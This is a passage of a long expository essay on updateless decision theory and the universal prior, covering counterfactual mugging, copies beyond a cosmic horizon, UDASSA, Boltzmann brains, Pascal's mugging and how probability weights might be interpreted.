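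Another reader imagined "No-mega", which gives $10,000 to people who would refuse Omega. If you will meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise, a policy of refusing is worth 10,000*p* on average and a policy of paying is worth 4,950(1 − *p*), so paying is better only if *p* is below about 0.33. Once Omega has appeared, an agent that updates can ignore No-mega, but an updateless agent must still count the worlds where it would have met No-mega instead.

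Defenders of paying answered that a world with Omega alone is more probable than one in which No-mega is also watching. They may well be right, but that is a claim about prior probabilities, and an agent that doesn't update can't use Omega's arrival as evidence for it. The agent needs some other basis for those probabilities, such as the simplicity of each world.

### An exact copy beyond the horizon

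The same way of choosing applies to outcomes that are real but the agent neither causes nor observes. Imagine that someone duplicates a captain and her daughter atom for atom, swaps the two daughters, and sends each new pair off in identical ships. The ships travel in opposite directions until no signal can ever pass between them. Each captain then finds she has enough spare power either to heat her own cabin, which is worth 1 to her, or to run a treatment for the girl on board, which is worth 3 to the girl's mother on the other ship. Assume that each captain cares only about her own comfort and her own daughter.

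| This captain's payoff | The other treats the girl | The other heats her cabin |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the girl | 3 | 0 |
| Heats her cabin | 4 | 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which neither captain will ever learn what happened to her daughter. Each captain gets 1 more by heating her cabin, whatever the other does. But they get 3 each if both treat the girls, and only 1 each if both heat their cabins.

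Philosophers disagree about what she should do because they interpret the word "if" differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. The expected utility of studying depends on the probability that the student passes *if* the student studies, and there is more than one way to understand that probability.

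A causal decision theorist asks what the act would bring about. Nothing the captain does can affect the other ship, so the chance *q* that her daughter gets the treatment is the same for both acts. Treating the girl on board is worth 3*q* and heating the cabin is worth 3*q* + 1, so she should heat the cabin.

An evidential decision theorist asks how probable each outcome is given that the agent performs the act. The other captain is an exact copy in exactly the same situation, so if both brains work deterministically, she will do whatever this captain does. This captain can therefore be certain of 3 if she treats the girl and of 1 if she heats the cabin. If the captains act alike only with probability *r*, treating the girl is worth 3*r* and heating the cabin is worth 4 − 3*r*, so treatment is better when *r* is above two thirds.

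On another, logical account, the two captains carry out a single computation in two places. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2009) recommends choosing as though one controlled the output of that abstract computation. If someone enters the same sum into two calculators, neither affects the other, but the same arithmetic determines what both display. Likewise, in UDT's treatment of the ships, the world program calls S twice with the same input, and the agent asks how the history would run if S returned "treat the girl". Wei Dai extends the idea to programs with different code from S that always give the same output, and to programs that return only part of that output, such as its first bit. The captains therefore needn't be physically identical. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) summarizes this as advice to think of yourself as all your copies at once.

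The evidential and logical accounts can disagree when two things are correlated without running the same computation. The usual example is a lesion that causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, in a world where smoking itself is harmless. On a simple evidential calculation, a person who would enjoy smoking should abstain, because smoking is evidence that she has the lesion. Many evidential decision theorists deny this, arguing that once she notices the urge to smoke, she already has that evidence and smoking adds nothing to it. On the logical account, the lesion doesn't run her decision procedure, so her choice has no bearing on whether she has it.

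But the logical account requires a way to work out what would be true if S returned a different output. For a fixed program and input, the output is a mathematical fact, so the agent has to reason from a mathematical falsehood without concluding that every statement is true. There is no agreed method for this. According to LessWrong, Wei Dai assesses the consequences of outputs in a roughly evidential way, while Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory keeps more of the causal approach.

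Defenders of the evidential and logical accounts point out that captains who treat the girls end up better off. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects this kind of argument in *On Functional Decision Theory*, where he discusses a puzzle with two transparent boxes, one of which always holds $1,000. A predictor puts a million dollars in the other if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind. Schwarz thinks the agent should take both boxes, because this guarantees $1,000 more than taking one, even though nearly everyone who takes only one box leaves with a million. Causal decision theorists can say something similar about the captain who heats her cabin. Her copy was going to heat the other cabin, so she could only get 1 or 0, never 3. Her opponents will answer that she could never have got 0 either, because exact copies can't choose differently. I don't think the payoffs alone can settle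 this, since the two sides disagree about which facts to hold fixed when comparing acts.

### Sticking to the earlier plan

The usual argument for not updating is that an agent who updates will disagree with its own earlier plans, which LessWrong calls dynamic inconsistency. If someone describes Omega's deal to an evidential decision theorist before the toss, she wants to be a person who pays, but she refuses after the coin lands tails. A causal decision theorist agrees to pay if Omega hasn't yet scanned her brain, because the scan will pick up her resolution. If Omega has already scanned it, she refuses even before the toss, because nothing she resolves now can change what the scan found.

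Threats raise the same issue without a supernatural predictor. In LessWrong's example, Alice says that she will hunt Bob down if he steals from her. Suppose that she loses 1 from a theft and another 5 from hunting him down. Once Bob has stolen something, revenge only adds to her losses. But suppose also that Bob can tell whether she carries out such threats, and that he steals with probability 0.1 if she does and 0.9 if she doesn't. Her expected loss is then 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 with a policy of revenge and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 with a policy of letting thefts go. UDT therefore recommends revenge even in the rare case where the threat has failed.

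Abram Demski, who has written about UDT for several years, argues against the natural view that it may be rational to *become* a person who pays Omega but irrational to pay. He treats a decision problem as a test of a decision procedure, which may be consulted more than once in the same problem. In counterfactual mugging, Omega consults the procedure on heads to make the prediction, and the agent consults it on tails. Demski judges the procedure by its average result, and a procedure that pays does better on average.

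Demski also argues from what makes something a single agent. A chinchilla's parts serve common purposes, since its teeth suit the grass it eats and its heart pumps blood to the muscles that carry it there. An agent's decisions do too, so good advice to one part of an agent shouldn't set it against the others. Someone who wants, before the toss, to pay afterwards but then refuses is working against herself.

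Demski accepts an exception to this second argument. The agent may want money in the actual world, whichever that turns out to be. She then learns a fact from the coin, but the coin also settles part of what she was trying to achieve, so she can refuse on tails without betraying an earlier purpose. Demski admits that he hasn't fully worked this out. He also considers it a real disadvantage of UDT that the agent needs a prior as well as her present beliefs, whereas a causal or evidential decision theorist can start from what she believes now.

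*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* offers a compromise for people who find these verdicts absurd. It keeps the recommendation to pay but explains it as cooperation with one's past self, which it treats as separate from the theory of rational choice. The payer could then admit that she gains nothing by paying and still pay, the way people keep promises.

### The case for using the evidence

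Someone who refuses to pay can say that the heads world isn't real. According to LessWrong's summary of the puzzle, Nesov himself pointed out that the slogan "rationalists should win" could count against paying, because the agent already knows that the coin didn't land heads. One of his readers proposed a version with higher stakes. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have filled ten regions the size of the observable universe with whatever humanity would most want. It landed tails, so Omega asks you to destroy the one region that exists. Judged by the odds before the toss, agreeing is an excellent deal, but few people would want to carry it out.

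Wei Dai's post suggests two replies. First, he points out that we can't rule out the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists physically. If it is true, the heads world is as real as ours. Second, even if it is false, an agent might care about mathematical structures whether or not they exist physically. But someone who doesn't already care about them has no obvious reason to start. The second reply also makes the weights look less like beliefs and more like a measure of how much the agent cares about each world.

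A symmetric version of the puzzle makes it harder to dismiss what would have happened had the coin landed the other way. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would also have paid on the opposite result. An agent who would pay on either result gains $9,900 in the actual world. An agent who considers only what her payment will cause refuses either way and gets nothing.

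She might avoid this problem by noticing that she is bound to make the same choice on heads and tails, so her paying now is evidence that she will receive the $10,000. This is ordinary evidential reasoning and needs no prior weights. But if Omega asks for $100 on heads and $200 on tails, the two choices differ, and paying $100 on heads is weaker evidence that she would have paid $200 on tails.

In some versions of the original puzzle, an agent can also update and still pay. Suppose that Omega makes its prediction by running a detailed simulation of her seeing tails, and she can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. If she gives each a probability of one half, and cares about the money that the real person would receive on heads, paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100, or $4,950 again. This reasoning may not apply if Omega predicts her choice by reading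 a summary of her character, since it might not simulate her at all.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) makes a more general argument against giving up updating. EDT is evidential decision theory, and anthropic updating means drawing conclusions about the world from who, where or when one is. The two seem to combine badly, because an agent that uses both can count its copies twice, once in judging how probable a world is and again in judging how much its choice achieves there. A bookmaker can then offer it bets at different times that it will accept but that together are certain to lose it money.

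DiGiovanni thinks the obvious fix, having evidential decision theorists stop updating in this way, is an oddly ad hoc way to form beliefs. An agent would have to work out which correlations matter to its choices before deciding how much to learn about the world from its evidence. Whether combining evidential decision theory with this kind of updating causes problems also depends on whether the agent is selfish or altruistic, and it would be strange for that to affect what the agent ought to believe.

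This is a strong objection to anyone who changes their beliefs to get better decisions. It is less clear that it applies to Wei Dai's theory, UDT, because the payer can be as certain as anyone else that the coin landed tails. Under UDT, she does not use that belief to discard the heads world when she chooses. But if the weights she acts on can differ from her beliefs, they must represent something other than her confidence.

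A reader of DiGiovanni's post replied with an argument from self-modification. An agent that expects its future self to update, and to care about itself in particular, will often prefer to change itself now so that it does neither. Over time, most agents in the universe might descend from ancestors that made this change, or might have been updateless from the start. If anthropic updating is correct, it would be odd if almost no agents did it. The reader was right to be unsure what to conclude, because a belief can be correct even if agents have good reasons to get rid of it.

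### Being updateless about mathematics

Omega could use the millionth decimal digit of pi instead of a coin. It would ask someone for $100 if the digit is odd, and pay her $10,000 if the digit is even and it predicts that she would have paid if asked. If she hasn't calculated the digit, she might give each case a probability of one half, so a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 to her. Omega then shows her a proof that the digit is odd and asks for the $100.

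We can coherently describe a world in which a coin that landed tails had landed heads, but not one in which the millionth digit of pi is even. The argument from earlier plans still applies, because before she saw the proof, she would have wanted to be a person who pays. To follow that plan, she would have to choose using a prior that doesn't yet include the digit.

It isn't clear how much mathematics such a prior should leave out. Many people know from school that the tenth decimal digit of pi is 5, and it would be strange to tell them to act as if they didn't know it. If the prior left out all mathematics, the agent couldn't work out that 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 is 4,950. But an agent whose prior included all of mathematics would refuse to pay, because the even case would have had zero weight from the beginning.

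What S returns on X is a mathematical fact, so a prior that included all of mathematics would include the agent's decision and leave it nothing to deliberate about. According to LessWrong, the UDT agent is an algorithm that has to be uncertain about its own output, and nobody has yet properly formalised this kind of uncertainty.

The problem also affects agents that never meet Omega. People usually decide better after thinking longer, and much of what they learn by thinking is logical or mathematical. An agent that fixes its policy before doing any of that thinking could be stuck with a poor one. If it waits, it may learn the facts that an updateless agent is supposed to ignore. There might be a good moment in between to choose a policy, but the theory doesn't identify it.

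In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Wei Dai (2023) says he isn't sure that UDT is "even on the right track". He also thinks that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, may have made a mistake in presenting functional decision theory, a variant of UDT, as a clear advance. He suggests that academic philosophers might have taken more interest in the message that decision theory has many more unsolved problems than anyone had realised.

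His list of open problems begins with indexical values, which are preferences that refer to "me", "here" or "now". The two captains had such values. Before the duplication there was one woman with one daughter, and she would have wanted both future captains to treat the girls. Afterwards each captain, if she thinks causally, prefers to heat her own cabin. UDT avoids the conflict by ranking complete histories, and such a ranking cannot express a preference for *my* daughter over an identical girl in an identical ship. But most people have such preferences, and the theory doesn't specify how to handle them.

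The same list includes the question of how to reason about what would follow if a program returned a different output. Wei Dai adds that an AI with access to its source code could at least pose a well-defined mathematical problem about how its decisions relate to those of other agents. Humans have no such code, so it is unclear how they should judge whether a stranger's decision depends on the same computation as their own. As far as he knew in 2023, no problem on his list had a definitive solution. By then he had mostly moved from decision theory to metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy makes progress.

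## Weighting worlds and places by their simplicity

An updateless agent needs a weight for every world before it sees any evidence, and UDT doesn't supply the weights. The usual candidate is the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964 as part of a general method of prediction. It quantifies a preference for simplicity. Mathematicians have proved strong theorems about it, but they cover only what an agent observes.

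### Programs written by tossing a coin

A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run. Its programs are strings of bits, and no program is the beginning of another, so the bits themselves determine where a program ends. If a fair coin toss decides each bit, the chance of producing a particular program of L bits is 2^−L.

The universal prior of a string *x* is the chance that the output of such a random program begins with *x*. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) gives the formula, which in slightly simpler notation is:

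M(*x*) = Σ 2^−|*p*|

The sum runs over every program *p* whose output begins with *x*, and |*p*| is the length of *p* in bits. Suppose that only three programs, of 5, 7 and 7 bits, print something that begins with 0101. Then M(0101) is 4/128 + 1/128 + 1/128, or 6/128. If the 5-bit program prints 0 next and the other two print 1, ordinary updating over the programs gives a probability of 4/6, or two thirds, that the next bit is 0.

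*A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (Hutter, 2010) explains why each extra bit should halve the weight, without assuming that simpler universes are more likely. It assumes instead that we are equally likely to live in the universe of any program up to some great length, say 100 bits. A 10-bit program still works if 90 bits of junk follow it, so 2^90 of the 100-bit strings generate its universe. A 13-bit program leaves room for only 87 bits of junk, so the three extra bits reduce the number of strings by a factor of eight.

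The philosopher Joe Carlsmith prefers a weaker argument. At most a thousand programs can each have a probability of a thousandth or more, because otherwise the total would exceed 1. The same goes for any other threshold, so sufficiently long programs must have tiny probabilities. But this argument doesn't lead to the halving rule, because it also allows a prior that favours longer programs up to a billion bits and only then starts to decline.

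Nobody can calculate the universal prior exactly. A program that has run for a million years without printing anything might print 0101 tomorrow, and no general method can rule this out. People who use the prior treat it as an ideal that real reasoning approximates.

### What the theorems guarantee

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, but the invariance theorem limits how much this matters. To run programs written for computer V on computer U, we can put an interpreter in front of them. If the interpreter takes *c* bits, anything V can produce needs at most *c* extra bits on U. The same is true in the other direction, perhaps with a different constant. If *c* is the larger of the two constants, changing the computer changes a description length by at most *c* bits, and so a weight by a factor of at most 2^*c*.

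Solomonoff's main theorem concerns prediction. Suppose that a computable probability distribution μ generates the observations. Let M_t and μ_t be the probabilities that the universal prior and the true distribution give to the next bit being 1, after the same past. Then:

Σ E[(M_t − μ_t)²] ≤ ½ ln 2 × K(μ)

The sum covers all times *t*, E is the average over the pasts that μ might produce, and K(μ) is the description length of μ. The total squared error over an endless future therefore has a finite upper bound, which *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes as the key result that justifies the method for long sequences of low complexity. If μ takes 1,000 bits to describe, the bound is about 347. On average, fewer than 35,000 predictions are off by more than 0.1, even out of trillions.

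The reason is easiest to see when a single deterministic program of K bits generates the observations. It starts with a weight of 2^−K and never loses it, because it never conflicts with an observation. Whenever the prior gives the actual next bit a probability of one half or less, programs with at least half of the remaining weight drop out. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 2^−K, so this can happen at most K times.

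*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) stresses that the agent needs to know only that the true distribution is computable. The theorem also holds on every universal computer, since changing the computer adds at most *c* to K(μ).

### What they leave open

If two programs, A and B, agree on everything the agent will ever observe, updating never changes the ratio of their weights. The error bound doesn't help, because an agent that favours the wrong program makes no prediction errors.

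Suppose A is ordinary physics and B is the rival from the colony ship example, which adds a clause deleting whatever crosses the horizon. If that clause takes 30 extra bits to state, B has 2^−30 times the weight of A, or about one billionth, so the launchers can ignore B. With a probability of 0.9 that the ship survives under ordinary physics, launching is still worth 70.

On another computer, deletion might be part of the basic instructions, and a law that leaves distant things alone might need 30 bits to switch deletion off. The ratio would then be a billion to one in favour of deletion, and launching would be worth −20. A 30-bit interpreter is enough to cause this reversal, because changing computers can shorten one law by 30 bits and lengthen the other by 30. Both computers predict everything that anyone on Earth will see equally well, so no observation made here will ever favour one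 over the other.

If the laws differed in something observable, evidence would soon settle the matter. Sixty observations that one law predicts with certainty and the other treats as fair coin tosses would shift the ratio by a factor of 2^60, the entire difference between the two computers. Defenders of the universal prior are right that the choice of computer stops mattering in cases like this, but it still matters for the colony, where no observation favors one law over the other.

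Carlsmith describes a stranger version of the problem that involves the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules and can imitate any computer. On some computers, the shortest program that prints your observations might run the Game of Life for a very long time until a pattern in it happened to simulate our physics. Anyone who looked inside that program to learn what lies behind the observable world would find a grid of cells, but the program's success at prediction would be no evidence that the grid exists.

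### When a world has too many moments

Weighting worlds by simplicity also fails to keep expected utility finite. If for every number *n* there is a world with an *n*-bit program and 2^*n* thriving colonies, each such world contributes 2^−*n* × 2^*n* = 1 to the weighted number of colonies, so the sum over all *n* is infinite. A similar problem arises in a single endless world that already has infinitely many thriving colonies. One more doesn't raise the total, so the total gives the launchers no reason to launch.

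Prediction runs into difficulties too. Hutter gives the example of a string made by writing the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on, one after another. A very short program produces this string, which contains every finite pattern of bits, including a complete record of our universe if a finite record is possible. The program is a perfect theory of everything, but it is useless for prediction until someone specifies where in the string we are, which takes about as many bits as writing out the record.

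Hutter therefore judges a theory by the length of its world program plus the length of a second program that finds the observer. For ordinary cosmology, the second program is much shorter than the first. He estimates that about 75 bits are enough to pick out the Sun from all the stars there have been, 3 more to pick out the Earth from eight planets, and 33 more to pick out one person from seven billion. Picking out a particular tenth of a second in an eighty-year life would take about 35 more, for a total of about 146 bits. Hutter guesses that a program for known physics would fill about 20,000 bytes, or perhaps a tenth of that in its shortest form, which is still 16,000 bits.

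UDASSA (the universal distribution plus the absolute self-selection assumption) uses the same two lengths to weight every observer-moment, which is one observer's experience at a single moment. Wei Dai proposed it on a mailing list in the late 1990s but has since rejected it. Hal Finney, a cryptographer, later wrote a *Summary of UDASSA*. In 2011 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defended it as the only approach to such questions that he would trust for a real decision, though he said it had serious shortcomings.

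The first half of the name refers to the universal prior. The second is the assumption that you should think of your present moment as a random draw from all observer-moments, with the prior as their weights. Finney strongly suspects that most of the weight of moments like ours comes from programs with two parts, one that generates a universe and one that selects an observer in it. If the world program has |*w*| bits and the locating program has |*l*| bits, the moment has a weight of about 2^−(|*w*| + |*l*|). An act can then be evaluated moment by moment:

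EU(*a*) = Σ 2^−(|*w*| + |*l*|) × *u*(*a*, *w*, *l*)

Here *u*(*a*, *w*, *l*) is how good the moment at address *l* in world *w* is if the agent does *a*. No address is the beginning of another, so the probabilities of producing them by coin tosses add up to at most 1. The moments of a world therefore have a total weight of at most 2^−|*w*|, even if there are infinitely many. If *u* is also bounded, the expected utility is finite.

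Suppose the launchers have one relief ship and two settlements in need, both beyond the horizon. A 20-bit program locates the first settlement and a 23-bit program locates the second. (Real addresses would be much longer, but only the difference matters.) The world program is the same for both, so it cancels out, and the first settlement gets 2^−20 / 2^−23 = 8 times the weight of the second. A ship that would do 10 units of good at the first settlement should go to the second only if it would do more than 80 there. If the second settlement also belonged to a different world, whose program was 4 bits longer, the threshold would be 1,280 units.

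### Boltzmann brains

One reason to accept such an odd rule is that it seems to solve a problem in cosmology. A Boltzmann brain is an observer that forms by chance from randomly moving particles, has a moment of experience with false memories of an orderly past, and falls apart. In some models, the universe spends an endless time in thermal disorder, and Boltzmann brains vastly outnumber ordinary observers. Simply counting observers then suggests that you are a Boltzmann brain.

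*Realism about the external world* (2026) uses the physicist Sean Carroll's term "cognitive instability" for the problem with believing that you are a Boltzmann brain. If you are one, your memories of learning physics are false, so you have no reason to trust the model that led you to that belief. Many cosmologists conclude that we should reject any model with too many such brains.

Under UDASSA, the weight of a group of brains depends on how long each brain's address is, as well as on how many brains there are. Suppose an exact copy of your present brain state forms by chance about once in 2^N attempts, where N is at least the number of atoms in your brain. Specifying the attempt on which it first forms takes about N bits, so the copy has a weight of around 2^−N. Later copies have even longer addresses, and their combined weight is still almost zero.

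In 2026 a commenter on LessWrong noticed a much shorter address. It consists of the address of your real brain plus an instruction to find the first exact copy that forms in the disorder after the stars have died. The length of this instruction doesn't depend on N. If it takes 20 bits, your Boltzmann copy has about a millionth of your weight, which is small but far more than 2^−N. The commenter also pointed out that some computers would search the late universe by default and need an extra 20 bits to find the real brain. On those computers the Boltzmann copy would have more weight than you, and no amount of further observation would change that.

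The correction probably changes few decisions. A Boltzmann brain falls apart before it can affect anything, so it adds about the same amount to the value of every act and cancels out when we compare acts, even if it has most of the weight. But the correction weakens the claim that simplicity alone shows we are not Boltzmann brains, since the answer now depends on 20 bits and a choice of computer.

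UDASSA also doesn't determine what you should expect to experience next, because it weights each moment separately. In Wei Dai's example, someone is copied and then the copy is copied, which leaves three people. It is unclear whether the original person should have expected to remain the original with probability one half or one third. UDASSA gives each of the resulting moments a weight but doesn't connect any of them to the person before the copying.

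A related theory called algorithmic idealism does make such predictions. In *Law without law* (2017), a man called Bob lives on a planet in a universe with about 10^90 Boltzmann brains that contain perfect copies of his current state. On this theory, Bob can't meaningfully ask which of these bodies he is, because he is the state they share. If *x* is that state, the probability that he next learns *y* is the universal prior's conditional probability, M(*xy*)/M(*x*), which doesn't depend on the number of Boltzmann brains. The simplest continuation of an orderly life is more order, so Bob should expect, in the words of *Algorithmic idealism* (2024), "business as usual on Earth".

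*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that the Boltzmann brain problem comes from the agent's prior rather than from cosmology. An agent's next hundred bits of observation could be any of 2^100 sequences, almost all of which look like noise. If the agent gave them equal weight, it would expect its orderly observations to give way to noise, even in a universe without Boltzmann brains. An agent with a universal prior expects order even if it knows that the universe is full of them. On this view, cosmologists have no reason to reject a model for containing too many Boltzmann brains.

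That conclusion depends on accepting the theory's account of what an observer is. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) warns against saying that the problem has gone away for cosmology as a whole, and notes that the participants in the 2026 collaboration still disagree about it. Someone who thinks there is a fact about which body she has can accept the whole calculation for Bob and still wonder which body is hers. But she needs an assumption that the cosmological model doesn't provide to get from "there are many more Boltzmann brains" to "I am probably one".

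### Pascal's mugging

In a friendly version of Yudkowsky's puzzle Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks you for five dollars and promises to use magic powers from outside our universe to create 3↑↑↑3 happy people. This number is a tower of more than seven trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. You will never be able to check whether he kept his promise. His story is very improbable, but under a simplicity prior on worlds it is nowhere near as improbable as the number is large, because a short program can specify the number. Paying him therefore maximizes ordinary expected utility.

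Under UDASSA, the promised people share the weight of their world. If there are N of them, a typical one needs an address of about log₂ N bits and so gets about 1/N of that weight. Their total weight is about the same for any N, so the stranger gains nothing by promising more people.

Even so, he might succeed. Suppose the ordinary world has weight *W*, and the moments in which you would enjoy an ice cream bought with the five dollars weigh *W* × 2^−130 altogether. A world in which the stranger has the powers he claims takes another *k* bits to describe, so all of its people together weigh at most *W* × 2^−*k*. Assume their moments are about as good as yours. If *k* is 200, his offer is worth at most 2^−70 ice creams and you should keep your money. If *k* is 100, it could be worth as much as 2^30 ice creams.

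Other people who make the same decision for the same reasons also count. Most of them are presumably facing liars, which strengthens the case for the ice cream, though it's hard to say by how much. The argument also needs a limit on how good one moment can be. Otherwise, the stranger could promise a single moment of unimaginable bliss at a place that is simple to specify.

### Quantum coins

Quantum mechanics appears to contain real randomness, which is hard to reconcile with a preference for simple outcomes. The Born rule gives the probability of each result of a measurement as the square of the size of a number called the amplitude. *Born probabilities vs. the universal prior* considers an observer who has watched a million tosses of a fair quantum coin and seen no pattern. The Born rule gives each possible sequence for the next thousand tosses, including a thousand heads, a probability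 of 2^−1000.

But a sequence of a thousand heads has a very short description. If a 30-bit program can print it, weighting single outcomes by their simplicity makes it 2^970 times as probable as a typical sequence, which needs a program of about 1,000 bits. UDASSA seems to have the same problem, because an observer who has just seen a thousand heads has a shorter address than one who has seen a typical sequence.

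The conflict is worse for an endless series of tosses. A deterministic program has finite length, so it can only print a series that follows some rule. If every hypothesis must be such a program, the tosses must come from a pseudorandom generator, a short procedure whose output only looks random. Nobody has found any sign of one in quantum experiments.

Letting programs describe probability distributions as well as single outcomes fixes this problem. A program that specifies fair tosses might take 20 bits. It divides its weight of 2^−20 equally among the 2^1000 possible sequences. The patternless sequences together get nearly all of that weight, though each one gets very little.

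Hutter scores a probabilistic theory by adding its length in bits to the number of bits needed to specify the data given the theory, which is −log₂ of the probability that the theory gave to the data. After a million tosses, the fair-coin theory scores 20 bits for its length plus 1,000,000 for the data. A theory on which the coin was fair until now and will land heads from here on explains the past equally well but needs an extra instruction for the switch. If that instruction takes 40 bits, the switching theory has about a trillionth of the fair-coin theory's weight. So the observer should expect more random-looking tosses, just as she would expect any other law to continue.

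The same score can still reveal a hidden generator. The binary digits of pi look like fair coin tosses, and the fair-coin theory needs one bit for each digit. A program that calculates pi needs only a fixed number of bits, so it scores better once the series is long enough.

*Born probabilities vs. the universal prior* accepts that the Born rule is computable and therefore somewhere in the universal mixture, but objects that the remaining bias towards simple sequences should show up in experiments and doesn't. Solomonoff's bound answers this fairly well. If the fair-coin distribution takes 20 bits to describe, the total squared error over all tosses, past and future, is on average at most about 7, so a bias large enough to notice couldn't last. Solomonoff's theory already includes such a mixture, since according to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, a suitable mixture of computable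 distributions coincides with the prior that sums over programs.

In UDASSA, the repair means that an address includes one bit for each fair toss in an observer's past. If someone has a weight of 2^−*m* before a toss, the versions of her who see heads and tails each have a weight of 2^−(*m*+1). Helping only the version who sees heads counts half as much as helping both, as in an ordinary calculation with a fair coin. Christiano doesn't claim that this explains why the Born rule holds instead of some other rule. He thinks that the rule for selecting observers is as much a part of the laws of physics as anything else, and that we learn it in the same way.

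### Which computer, and which address?

Carlsmith says that his biggest complaint about the universal prior is probably how quickly people move from a vague liking for simple theories to the halving rule, with little argument. He is also not much reassured that changing the computer matters only up to a finite constant, because that constant can be very large. Someone who wants to predict that her desk will turn into an elephant can choose a computer on which the shortest programs print that outcome. According to the theorems, she will eventually recover from this mistake, but that may take longer than her lifetime.

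Supporters answer that nobody would use such a computer. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* says that the translation constant between reasonable machines is of reasonable size, and that no other easily computable prior gives a much better bound. Most people who discuss the subject imagine something like an ordinary programming language. Carlsmith replies that we then need to know which computers are simple or natural, but the theory was supposed to define simplicity. If we measure one computer's simplicity by the length of its description on another, the same question arises about the second.

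Appealing to reasonable machines works well enough for the desk. But 30 bits, less than four bytes, reversed the decision about the colony ship, and few would call a constant that small unreasonable. One could say that the choice of computer expresses what a person cares about and so can't be mistaken, but that gives up the idea that the prior is a guide to what is probably true.

The locating program adds another uncertainty. Carlsmith imagines ten identical people in a row of rooms. Prime numbers mark the rooms from left to right, the hats get larger from right to left, and every second hat has a pigeon on it. He does not know whether the shortest address for one of these people would use the primes, the hats or the pigeons, and he suspects that enthusiasts choose whichever locating program gives the answer they already wanted. He also doubts that the shortest program has to specify the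 world and the address separately, since a program that mixed the two might be shorter.

We don't know the addresses, so we have no reason to favour any of the ten people and could give them equal weight. Carlsmith considers this the best available option. But it replaces the prior with a guess about the prior, and it doesn't work for an infinite row of rooms, where equal weights can't add up to 1.

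### Worlds that no computer can run

Every world in the sum is the output of a program, so worlds that no program can generate get no weight. Wei Dai's example is a halting oracle, a device that correctly reports whether any program you give it will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computer can do this. If we found a black box that seemed to be a halting oracle and passed every test we could think of, we would probably start to believe that it was one. An agent with the universal prior could never believe this, because updating can't raise a weight of zero.

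The agent would still predict the box's answers very well. Suppose you ask the box whether each of the first million programs on some list will finish. If you knew how many of them will, you could run them all side by side until that many had finished, and you would know that the rest never will. A number up to a million takes about 20 bits. So a program that prints all million answers correctly needs only a fixed set of instructions and little more than 20 extra bits, and the agent can be badly surprised only about as many times as that program has bits. The agent needs a few more bits for each longer list, and it never concludes that the box is an oracle.

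This is a good reply for an agent that only wants to predict what it will see, but it doesn't help an agent that cares about outcomes it cannot observe. If a world with real halting oracles contained a billion people in need, the agent would give them no weight in its decisions, and no observation would ever correct this.

Hutter gives some reasons to think we can do without such worlds. Any physical theory we can state in standard set theory has a model with only countably many elements, so physics doesn't strictly require a continuum. But something can be countable without being computable. For example, the full list of a halting oracle's answers is countable, but no program can print it.

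Another suggestion is to use the universal prior only for the share of one's confidence that goes to computable worlds. Carlsmith prefers this to ignoring uncomputable worlds, since it seems odd for a prior meant to keep possibilities open to exclude them from the start. The agent would then need another way to set the size of that share.

### People with long addresses

UDASSA's unequal weights are harder to accept when the places have people in them. Carlsmith imagines a million identical men called Joe in numbered rooms, and supposes that the shortest address for each is his room number in binary. Room 1 needs one digit and room 10 needs four, so the Joe in room 1 has eight times the weight of the Joe in room 10. (Carlsmith's figure is 27, because his computer uses three symbols instead of two.) The two men are equally real and have the same experiences. To Carlsmith, a rule that would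 give the first Joe a lollipop before saving another Joe's arm looks like prejudice.

He also tests the weights as a guide to belief. You wake once in room 1 and once in room 2, with no memory of the other waking, and on his three-symbol computer room 1 has three times the weight of room 2. In each room you are offered a bet that pays $30 if you are in room 1 and costs $70 if you are in room 2. The weights give the rooms probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, so the bet has an expected value of $5, and you accept it if you care only about your present waking. Because you accept in both rooms, you always lose $40 in total.

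Christiano gives an example in which unequal weights look more attractive. A computer two atoms thick is running a simulation of you, and someone slices it into two working computers, each one atom thick. If slicing doubles the number of people who matter, the second person should appear at some point during the process, and it's hard to say when. On UDASSA nothing changes, because each layer had its own address before the slicing and still has it afterwards.

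A drawback of this weighting is that you count for twice as much when you are simulated on a computer that is twice as thick. Wei Dai asks whether you would really be indifferent between moving to a computer half as thick, which you would not feel, and tossing a coin to decide whether to shut the simulation down.

If the number of people is infinite, their weights cannot all be equal, because equal positive weights would add up to infinity and weights of zero would add up to zero. Carlsmith accepts this as the best argument for unequal weights, but it is no reason to rank one man above another in a group of ten.

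The repair for quantum coins also helps somewhat here. One short program can pick a room at random from the million, which gives every Joe an equal share of the program's weight. Most of the room numbers have no short description, so this share could be nearly all the weight those rooms get, and most of the men would count about equally. The Joe in room 1 gets the same share plus the weight of his short address.

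## Reading probability as how much one cares about a world

Favouring the Joe in room 1 over the Joe in room 10 may be prejudice, depending on what their weights measure. If the Joe in room 1 somehow exists eight times as much, an agent who favours him is responding to a fact about him. If the weights measure only how much the agent cares, the agent is favouring him for having a short room number, which is an odd reason. Someone can do all the calculations in UDT and UDASSA without choosing between these accounts, but the choice affects whether anyone's weights can be wrong.

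### Four things a weight could mean

Suppose worlds A and B both fit everything an agent will ever observe, and the agent gives A a weight of 0.75 and B a weight of 0.25. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Wei Dai lists four ways to interpret such weights, all of which he has considered or held, and finds something wrong with each.

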